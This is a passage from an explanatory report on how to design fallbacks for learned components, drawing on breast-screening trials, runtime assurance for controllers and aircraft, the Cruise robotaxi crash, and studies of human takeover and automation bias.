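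*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first report, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, explains how the researchers divided the work. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also see marks on suspicious areas. If Transpara failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual. The software controlled only how many radiologists read each examination. It never cleared or recalled a woman by itself, so coverage in the strict sense was zero.

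Among the first 39,996 women in the Transpara group, 306 received no score. The others divided as follows:

| Score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The second radiologist's time went to the 7% of examinations that contained 85% of the cancers found. These figures can't show how many cancers the single readers overlooked. For that, the researchers waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found and the workload for the whole trial, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported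 mammography screening*, reported the rest:

| | With Transpara | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for such a reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the result meets that standard but does not establish that the software reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless reported a 12% reduction as an achievement of the trial. *European Cancer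 Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gave the same figure but noted that it was not statistically significant.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it comes from the additional cancers found at screening. Screening found 76 more cancers with Transpara, while the rates imply about 82 interval cancers with it and 93 without. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Lång and colleagues raised this concern because the early results included more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The full trial found 68 of these with Transpara and 45 without. Hernström and colleagues answer that about half of the increase was high-grade and that the lowest grade, which is the least likely to progress, did not increase. They also found 270 invasive cancers with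 Transpara and 217 without. The European panel accepts this as a sign of real benefit. More screening rounds should help settle the matter, because detecting dangerous cancers early ought to leave fewer of them to find later.

Interval cancers also resemble the misses left at the pipe plant. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on past examinations. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the version used in MASAI. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of interval cancers would therefore go to a single reader, and a better reader might not find them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025),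 radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and in 69% of cases they could see no sign of cancer.

### Breast screening in Germany

The PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which used a different program, Vara MG, and divided the work differently. Two radiologists still read every examination. The program tagged 57% of examinations "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a safety net. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, the program prompted a second look at a marked area. It gave no advice on the remaining examinations. The idea goes back to *Combining the strengths of radiologists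 and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that the software handle the cases it could assess with high certainty and refer the others to radiologists.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the program and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled about the same share of women for further tests in both groups. The safety net appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these, and those changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

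The adjustment matters a great deal because the radiologists chose when to use the program. Some read the "normal" examinations with it and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because that software had a better zoom. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8%. To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall in either group, given the radiologists involved and the program's tag. They then tested the correction on a placebo comparison, in which the program could have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. This is a good check, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain. MASAI avoided this problem because it used random assignment.

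Overdiagnosis is also a larger worry in PRAIM. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, accounted for 0.6 of the one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to show whether the additional detection leads to fewer interval cancers.

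From the PRAIM data, Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody read the "normal" examinations, reading work would fall by 57% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still be 16.7% higher than without the program. In the group that used the program, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged "normal", or one in about 7,700. Under Chow's rule, leaving these examinations unread would make sense only if missing a cancer were a smaller loss than about 7,700 double readings plus the distress and expense of the roughly 94 needless recalls that came with each cancer found.

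The true number of cancers among the examinations tagged "normal" is probably higher than 20. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, compared with 30 on those without a tag, and may have overlooked some cancers. When neither radiologist used the program, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that it would have tagged "normal", almost twice the rate found among those it did tag. The numbers are small and the radiologists chose their own cases, so this is only weak evidence that the tag itself leads radiologists to miss cancers.

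### Applying the results elsewhere

A small change in the referral rule can alter both the workload and the number of cancers missed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two rules for replacing a second human reading. One reduced the work by 44% but missed a cancer that routine double reading had found, while a more cautious rule reduced it by 37% and missed none. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, compared ways of using the software and found that triage consistently halved the workload. Replacing the second reader in every case, however, could move work to the meetings that settle disagreements.

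MASAI's results come from one country, one program and one make of mammography machine, with mostly experienced radiologists. Hall (2026) interviewed three American specialists about the trial in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*. On the limits of population and equipment, Wendie Berg replied that other researchers had validated Transpara widely on other populations and machines. Berg and Stamatia Destounis both cautioned that the trial covered a single round of screening. Amy Patel questioned whether the results apply in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate. The cardiologist Eric Topol expects that American clinics could still save much work by having software read the lowest-risk scans. That would remove the only human reader of those scans, which neither MASAI nor PRAIM tried.

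The United Kingdom's National Health Service has begun recruiting for a larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will cost £10 million and last three years.

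## Choosing an operating method for each kind of failure

Referring an input to a person is only one of several operating methods, and the right one depends on how the component fails. Referral works for a mammogram because the patient comes to no harm while waiting for a second radiologist. It doesn't work for a car that has stopped detecting the vehicle in front, because there is no time for a person to respond. It also doesn't help when a photograph of a pipe was taken through a wet lens. An engineer has plenty of time to examine the photograph, but can see no more of the pipe than the component could.

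### Questions that decide the match

Developers can narrow the choice by asking five things about each failure they found in testing:

- Does anything detect it? Most methods begin with an alarm, so they do nothing about a silent failure.
- How long is it until harm? The time to detect the failure plus the time to respond has to be shorter than this.
- Is there a safe state, and can the system reach it without relying on whatever has just failed?
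- Would a person do better on these very inputs? A person who beats the component on average may still do no better on smeared pictures.
- Do failures come singly or together? Reviewers can handle ten rejected photographs a day, but not a thousand on one wet morning. A power cut in San Francisco caused a similar rush when many robotaxis needed help at once.

The Liaison Council's levels state how much protection a use needs, and these questions help to choose the kind. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, reaches a similar position. Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in a learned component on its own, so the argument for using one has to cover the whole system. The owner can argue that the component's failures do no harm, that something else in the system prevents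 the harm, or that the component removes bigger risks than it adds.

### Rejecting the input and asking again

The simplest response to a bad input is to refuse it and ask for another. Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a guide for product designers, recommends explaining why the system can't give a result and what the user could do instead. For the pipe camera, the message "water on the lens, wipe it and retake" is more useful than "error".

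Asking for the input again works when the cause of the failure is likely to be gone by the next attempt. If 20% of pictures fail for chance reasons, such as a shaking hand, a second attempt cuts the failure rate to 4% and a third to 0.8%. Repeated attempts don't help when the room is too bright, because every picture will have the same problem.

Clinics in Thailand had this second kind of problem when nurses used a Google system to check photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports observations from eleven clinics. The system rejected images below a strict standard of quality, which protected patients from grades based on blurred or dark images. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images.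 Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, so retaking an image often didn't help. Under the rules, the patient then had to see a specialist, which could mean a journey and a day off work. Nurses were frustrated, particularly when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye.

The method was reasonable in principle, because the system detected bad pictures, the disease usually progresses slowly, and withholding a grade is safer than guessing. But the clinics' rooms were always too bright, and having patients travel after a rejection was far too great a burden for a failure that affected a fifth of the images. Before the system arrived, nurses had sent photographs to an eye specialist to read. That was slow, but doing it for the rejected pictures would have spared some patients the journey, and darkening the rooms would have dealt with the cause.

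### Giving a cautious default

A default is a fixed output that the system uses in place of the component's own. It needs no human involvement and takes almost no time, so it also works when there are many failures. The architects whom Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed used defaults to keep systems running when a model had problems.

The cautious default depends on which error would do more harm. If the pipe camera produces no usable grade, recording B leads to a follow-up, while recording C means the pipe is overlooked. The zero that replaces a missing flow reading is also a default, though probably nobody considered corrosion when choosing it. For a quantity that changes slowly, the last good value is often a better default, provided that it is used only for a limited time. A wall-thickness estimate may be usable for a week, but a car's distance from the vehicle ahead is out of date within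 a second.

Some systems have no default output that is cautious in every situation. For example, hard braking is sensible in a car park but dangerous with a lorry close behind. A default can also hide a broken sensor for months if nobody counts how often the system uses the default.

With a cap, the system uses the component's output but limits it to a fixed range. Myllyaho and colleagues cite an electric vehicle whose software limited speed and steering angle regardless of its learned controller's output. A plant could likewise let a component adjust a temperature by up to two degrees. If every permitted setting is harmless, the plant doesn't have to detect the component's mistakes. Adelard adds that every combination of settings must be harmless too, and that a random number generator would meet the same conditions. The plant therefore still needs evidence that the component is useful.

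### Switching to a simpler function

A system that can't pause needs something else to take over. In the Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, a learned controller normally runs the machine while a monitor watches the machine's condition and switches control to a simpler backup before that condition becomes dangerous. Engineers have been able to verify the backup. The learned controller remains as unpredictable as before, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the design lets it control the machine only while the safety conditions hold.

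The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. Suppose a robot is heading for a wall at speed v, the switch takes t seconds, and the backup brakes at a rate a. The robot needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 3 metres a second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², the robot's stopping distance d is 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8 metres. With a delay of half a second, it is 3 metres. If the monitor hands control to the backup only when the robot is 1.5 metres from the wall, the backup can't prevent the crash, even though the monitor has detected the danger correctly.

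Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built this for a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright. A small neural network does the balancing, and a standard linear controller is the backup. Four numbers, two angles and their rates of change, make up the state x. The researchers estimated the region from which the backup can bring the rod upright again, and described it with a matrix P:

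xᵀPx < 1

The left-hand side is near 0 when the rod is almost upright and still. The monitor computes it every 2 milliseconds and switches to the backup if it reaches 1. The network regains control only when the value falls below 0.1. Without that gap, the two controllers could alternate rapidly at the boundary. The monitor also switches if the network's output is late. This is a realistic risk, because the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. When someone pushed the rod hard, it drifted towards falling under the network's control, the backup recovered it, and the network resumed control.

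In principle, one bad command could still carry the rod from inside the region to a point beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues say the monitor should therefore test the predicted next state, not the present one. They left this out because computing time was limited and their estimated region was well inside the true one. The problem never arose in their experiments. To check the region, they simulated points along its edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The backup recovered the rod from every point, though they note that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

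A cautious estimate of the recoverable region makes the backup take over at times when the learned controller is doing no harm. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots. The robot has several verified backups and computes the recoverable region for current conditions as it drives, which gives the learned controller more freedom to act.

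Runtime assurance is the general name for such supervision. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without an abrupt switch, flown on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, a level half-turn. If the aircraft could complete the turn within its limits, its present state is safe. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes more of the backup's commands into the pilot's.

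The pilot tried to break the limits by flying toward a forbidden area or pulling hard on the stick. The software completed all 14 test points, and the aircraft stayed out of the forbidden area and within its altitude limits. It exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the model simplified how the real controls respond. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the software, and at the lower limit the software intervened earlier than necessary. Taking more control from the pilot would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some.

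These flights are good evidence that the supervision works on a real, fast machine. They are weaker evidence for learned components, because a human was flying, and a neural network may produce stranger commands than a test pilot does. The limits were also on quantities that the aircraft can measure directly, whereas a monitor that needs a camera to detect danger depends on interpreting the image correctly.

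Adelard's more basic objection is that there will seldom be a conventional program to switch to, because the owner would have used one in the first place if it could do the component's job. That is true of grading rust from photographs. But a backup may only have to keep the machine out of danger, as the half-turn does, and a much simpler program can often do that.

### Stopping in a safe state

Nesti and colleagues also built a rover that drives down a corridor under the control of a neural network. A lidar measures the distance to obstacles ten times a second. As the rover nears an obstacle, simple rules limit its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre a second, then stop it until a person lets it continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command came within 0.1 seconds.

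Stopping suits this rover because it does no harm standing still in a corridor. The stopping rules also use only the lidar, so a camera problem can't disable them. The corridor was about two metres wide, so large stopping zones at the sides would have stopped the rover constantly. As a compromise, the researchers made the side zones smaller and relied partly on the network's normal top speed of 1 metre a second. Anyone who later installs a faster network would have to recheck that assumption.

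On a public road, a safe state is harder to define. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) published, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mainly concerns what the company told regulators. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used it and an accompanying technical analysis to reconstruct the collision:

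| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software slow the car down |
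| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 6 metres (20 feet) at up to 12 km/h. She was badly injured but survived. Without the wheel slip, it might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

The pull-over was a fallback that Cruise had designed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition clear of traffic. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the consultancy Exponent found that the car pulled over because its software had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's position wrong. The fallback therefore relied on information that the collision had made unreliable. The car's side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person.

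The five questions point instead to keeping the car still. It had already stopped, and the software had detected a collision but not what kind. Waiting would have gained time for the remote staff, who connected a few seconds later. They could also judge the collision better than the software, since they had seen and heard the impact. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least their permission to move, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian nearby and then lost track of her. He also points out that the standard term "minimal risk condition" means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

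Staying put after every collision would cause other harm. Cruise's cars had already caused conflict with the city by blocking traffic and emergency crews, so the company had a reason to clear the lane. A rule could have the vehicle pull over after scraping a parked car, but stay still if it may have hit a person until someone has checked.

What the remote staff knew also did not reach the people who needed it. Koopman found that these contractors seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, accusing the company of not disclosing the second movement. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise staff had intended to show officials the full video but did not point out the dragging. It also concluded that poor internet connections probably interfered with the video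 in three meetings.

### Passing the decision to a person

A person on the spot can take over when they have time to understand the situation and can perceive something that the component can't. Handing back control can be risky, as in Google PAIR's example of a navigation system that stops giving directions in an unfamiliar city at rush hour. Whoever takes over needs to know what is happening, what to do next and how to do it.

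Remote help is suitable when a machine can wait safely and a person can resolve the problem using its camera images. For example, a car stopped behind a parked van can wait while a remote operator judges whether the van is going to move. The Cruise staff connected quickly by most standards, but the car had set off three seconds earlier. Remote help also fails if the fault that stopped the machine has cut its connection, or if many machines need help at once.

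Both methods begin with an alarm. If a person decides every case and uses the component's answer as a second opinion, they can also catch silent errors. The radiologists in the German PRAIM study worked this way. The method makes sense when people are about as accurate as the component but make different mistakes, and when each case can wait. However, the plant saves little labour, and a reviewer who sees the component's grade of C before looking at the pipe may just agree with it. Asking for the reviewer's own grade first keeps the two opinions separate. Adelard notes that this much human involvement may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data. It also warns that an owner may have bought the component to employ less skilled staff, who are less able to see when it is wrong.

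### Acting only when two checks agree

An agreement rule allows an automatic action only if the component and an independent rule both approve. Suppose a plant wants to reopen a valve automatically once an area is clear of flammable vapour. A learned component judges this from camera images, and a conventional rule requires the gas detectors to read below a limit. With invented figures:

| | Component | Rule | Both |
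|---|---|---|---|
| Says "clear" when vapour remains | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Says "clear" when the area is clear | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

If errors are unrelated, as the last column assumes, dangerous reopenings are twenty times rarer than with the component alone, but the valve stays shut in 14.5% of the cases where it could have opened. A person can review those cases. Only reopening the valve should require agreement, since it is the risky action, and one vote for danger should be enough to close it.

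If a steam leak fogs the camera and also upsets the gas detectors, the 0.1% could rise to as much as 2%. Copies of one component are even more likely to fail together. According to *GURU*, the main concern about shared failures in nuclear plants' digital controls is software faults that every identical copy contains, and the established defence is to use different designs. Myllyaho and colleagues omitted voting among copies of one model from their list of designs because they saw no benefit in it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends pairing different algorithms or different kinds of sensor instead.

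Agreement rules work especially well when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. In one of Adelard's examples, engineers test a plan of action on a simulated copy of the plant before using it. A component that proposes nine bad plans for each good one may then be acceptable, as long as the simulation filters out the bad ones.

### Excluding the conditions

If no method makes a failure tolerable, the owner can stop using the component where the failure occurs. Waymo, for example, withdrew its cars from freeways. Exclusion is useful against silent failures because it requires neither an alarm for each error nor a quick response. However, the system must be able to check the boundary, so "no photographs after sunset" is easier to enforce than "no misleading shadows". Adelard suggests choosing a narrower ODD than the component could handle if a monitor can check the narrower one reliably.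 The owner can also change the surroundings, for instance by installing lamps and a light meter so that pictures are never too dark.

Conditions can change while the system is running. A car that is not allowed to drive in fog can meet fog halfway along a motorway, and then it needs one of the other operating methods to get off the road.

### Failure behaviours and methods

| How the component fails | Methods that suit | A poor choice, and why |
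|---|---|---|
| Alarm, months to spare, cause soon passes (wet lens) | Ask again | Referral: the person sees the same smear |
| Alarm, time to spare, cause persists (bright clinic room) | Change the conditions, or have a specialist read the picture | Asking again: the next picture is as bad |
| Output drops out or jumps for a moment | Hold the last good value briefly | Stopping: too many interruptions |
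| Alarm, seconds to spare, standing still is safe (box in a corridor) | Stop | Remote person: too slow |
| Alarm, seconds to spare, stopping impossible (aircraft near a limit) | Simpler verified function | Handing over: no time to understand the situation |
| No alarm, months to spare (rust in shadow) | A person decides every case, or patrols continue | Referral by alarm: nothing triggers it |
| No alarm, seconds to spare (lorry missed on a motorway) | Independent rule-based check, lower speed, exclusion | Any human fallback: nobody knows in time |
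| Many alarms at once (a wet week) | Default, or a safe state that needs nobody | Referral: a queue forms |
| Wrong, but always within a harmless range | Cap the output and carry on | Stopping: gains nothing |

A system usually needs several of these together, because one component can fail in most of the ways listed.

### A smeared photograph and a missed lorry

Two of these failures lead to opposite conclusions about which operating method to choose. The pipe camera sometimes receives a smeared picture and grades the pipe C, but a simple sharpness check catches most of them. The component that drives a car on a motorway never reports a white lorry stopped in the lane ahead against a bright sky.

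| | Smeared photograph | Missed lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Does anything detect it? | Usually, the sharpness check | No |
| How long until harm? | Months | About four seconds |
| Is there a safe state? | Yes, leave the pipe ungraded | No, a car standing in a motorway lane is in danger |
| Would a person do better? | Not with this picture | Yes, but only if already watching |
| Singly or together? | Together, on wet days | Mostly singly, more often in low sun |

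The plant should reject the smeared photograph and ask for another on a dry day. An engineer couldn't read it either, and would receive hundreds like it on wet days. The request needs a deadline, because a clear picture might never be possible if the pipe drips constantly. After two failed attempts, or a month, someone should go and look at the pipe. People are a good fallback because they can examine the pipe itself and have weeks to do it. The patrols are still needed for smeared pictures that pass the sharpness check.

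For the lorry, suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and normally begins to brake 120 metres before a stationary vehicle, so a supervising driver has no sign that anything is wrong until that point. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 45 + 64 = 109 metres to stop. That leaves 11 metres, or less than 0.4 seconds, to realise that the car isn't going to brake. Drivers who braked for every lorry without waiting to see what the car does would be safe, but they would be doing the driving themselves. A remote helper who took 5 seconds to connect would be too late, because the car would have covered 150 metres, and a louder alarm wouldn't help because this failure doesn't trigger one.

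A radar can detect the lorry without the camera, and a simple rule can start the brakes when the distance ahead is close to the distance needed to stop. Suppose tests show that the radar reliably detects a stationary lorry from 60 metres and the brakes start within 0.3 seconds. At 30 metres a second, the car travels 9 metres before the brakes start and another 64 metres while braking, so it would still hit the lorry, though much more slowly. At 25 metres a second, it needs about 52 metres and stops in time. The car should therefore drive no faster than 25 metres a second in low sun. Stopping in a motorway lane is still dangerous, but it is better than hitting the lorry. If the car has no second sensor that works in glare, its developers should not allow it to drive on motorways in low sun.

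Developers can sometimes remove silent errors before a system goes into use. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes software that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The correct advice already exists in a table, but the full table is too large for the memory of present flight computers. A neural network can store an approximation in much less space, but a wrong answer could turn an aircraft towards the other one, with little time to notice. The researchers therefore compared the network with the table at every entry and copied the entries that the network got wrong into a small correction table. In flight, the software would check the correction table first and use the network only if it found no correction there.

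The best networks matched at least 97% of the entries. Together with the corrections, they took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for advice on turning, and more than ten times less for advice on climbing and descending. The combined answers are right at every point of the original table. Camera inputs can't be checked this way because there is no complete list of them. The check also doesn't cover positions between the table's points, which real aircraft can occupy. The study used simplified versions of the advice, and the full tables are up to 10,000 times larger.

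## Checking that people can do what the fallback asks of them

The engineer, driver or remote assistant who takes over when a component fails is part of the system too, and developers can measure that person's response times and error rates. Testing the component alone, even on thousands of photographs, gives developers no information about either.

The person's job has four steps: noticing the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it. Suppose tests of drivers who must take over from an automated system on a motorway give these invented results:

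| Step | Time within which 95% of drivers finish | Drivers who fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 2 s | 2% |
| Understand what is wrong | 4 s | 5% |
| Decide whether to brake or steer | 1 s | 3% |
| Brake or steer well enough | 3 s | 4% |

If each failure rate applies to the drivers who got through the step before, the share who complete all four is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 87%. The fallback therefore fails for about one driver in eight, although no single step has a failure rate above 5%. The times add up to 10 seconds, so an alarm that comes 7 seconds before a collision is too late for many drivers.

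In some systems, the person who spots an error can't fix it and must report it to someone who can. Adelard therefore treats reporting a problem as a separate task from detecting it. At Cruise, reporting failed after the car dragged the pedestrian.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to brake, steer or press a button after an alarm or a hazard. The average over 520 experimental results was 2.72 seconds, and the results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average. Only five of the studies used real cars, and most of the others used simulators.

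The average time drivers take to resume control is a poor basis for timing an alarm. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the rest. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds, but some of the reviewed studies suggest this is too short for most drivers in real conditions.

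A driver who has touched the brake may not yet have the car under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* timed response and recovery separately in 540 takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, for a total of about the 7 seconds usually allowed. The slowest driver took 21.20 seconds to regain control after pressing the button.

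Some cars on sale give far less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. The alarms came 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the vehicles left the lane.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied what happens on real roads when drivers take over from driver-assistance systems. They excluded takeovers in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They tracked the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of 4 seconds.

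In 78.5% of those 2,031 takeovers, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, with or without steering, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Braking takes time to work, so this doesn't mean that the drivers made matters worse. But an alarm has to come early enough to allow for the danger growing a little after the driver responds.

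The same recordings also contain evidence in favour of human fallback. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 cases in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of them, that vehicle was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data. These cases resemble the missed lorry, but the drivers stepped in. However, the collection contains only takeovers, so it can't show how many drivers noticed nothing.

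Watching the road carefully may not be enough for a driver to take over well. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites research in which drivers who understood the traffic situation better did not take over more safely, while mental stress made takeovers worse.

### Accepting a wrong answer

A reviewer has more time than a driver but can still fail at the second step. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to grade mammograms next to suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For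 very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Real systems are wrong less often than that, and these readers had no patient waiting for the result. Even so, the drop is too large for developers to assume that an expert will overrule a bad answer.

### Missing what is rare

People also overlook things that they seldom find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered pictures for objects missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a similar effect in radiologists. They missed 12% of cancers in a test set in which half the cases were cancers, and 30% when the researchers slipped the same cases into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

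This matters for the plant that refers 1,250 photographs a month to reviewers. Only 25 of those photographs, or 2%, show corroded pipes. The earlier calculation assumed that reviewers find 90% of the corrosion. If the plant measured that figure on a test set with many corroded pipes, the reviewers could do much worse at work. Here is the effect of a fall to 70%:

| | Reviewers find 90% | Reviewers find 70% |
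|---|---|---|
| Missed by the reviewers, of 25 referred | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Missed by the component and not referred | 10.55 | 10.55 |
| All misses | about 13 | about 18 |

Without referral, the plant misses 19 corroded pipes a month. With the weaker reviewers, it spends 42 hours a month to prevent about one miss. The component alone would have missed 8.45 of the 25 referred pipes, so the reviewers have to find more than 16.55 of them, or 66%, for referral to reduce misses. If they find fewer, referral increases misses.

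### Losing the skill

A person who passes the test today may fail it in two years if the component does most of the work in the meantime. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that had introduced software that points out growths in the bowel. They examined only procedures that doctors carried out without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

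The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics, such as a heavier workload, may explain some of the drop. It also covered only a few months on either side of the change.

Some skills may fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' handling of the controls had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. A driver who takes over as the fallback also has to understand the situation and decide what to do, so checking only that the driver can still steer would not be enough.

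### Whether the pair does better than either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI help did better than people without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Pairs tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making decisions, and pairs did better in tasks that involved creating something.

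Few of these experiments divided the cases in advance, as referral does. The result is therefore stronger evidence against having a person check every answer than against sending people the cases they handle best.

Two randomised trials with doctors and the language model GPT-4 partly confirm the finding. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group. In a second trial by the same researchers, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors made decisions about treatment. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

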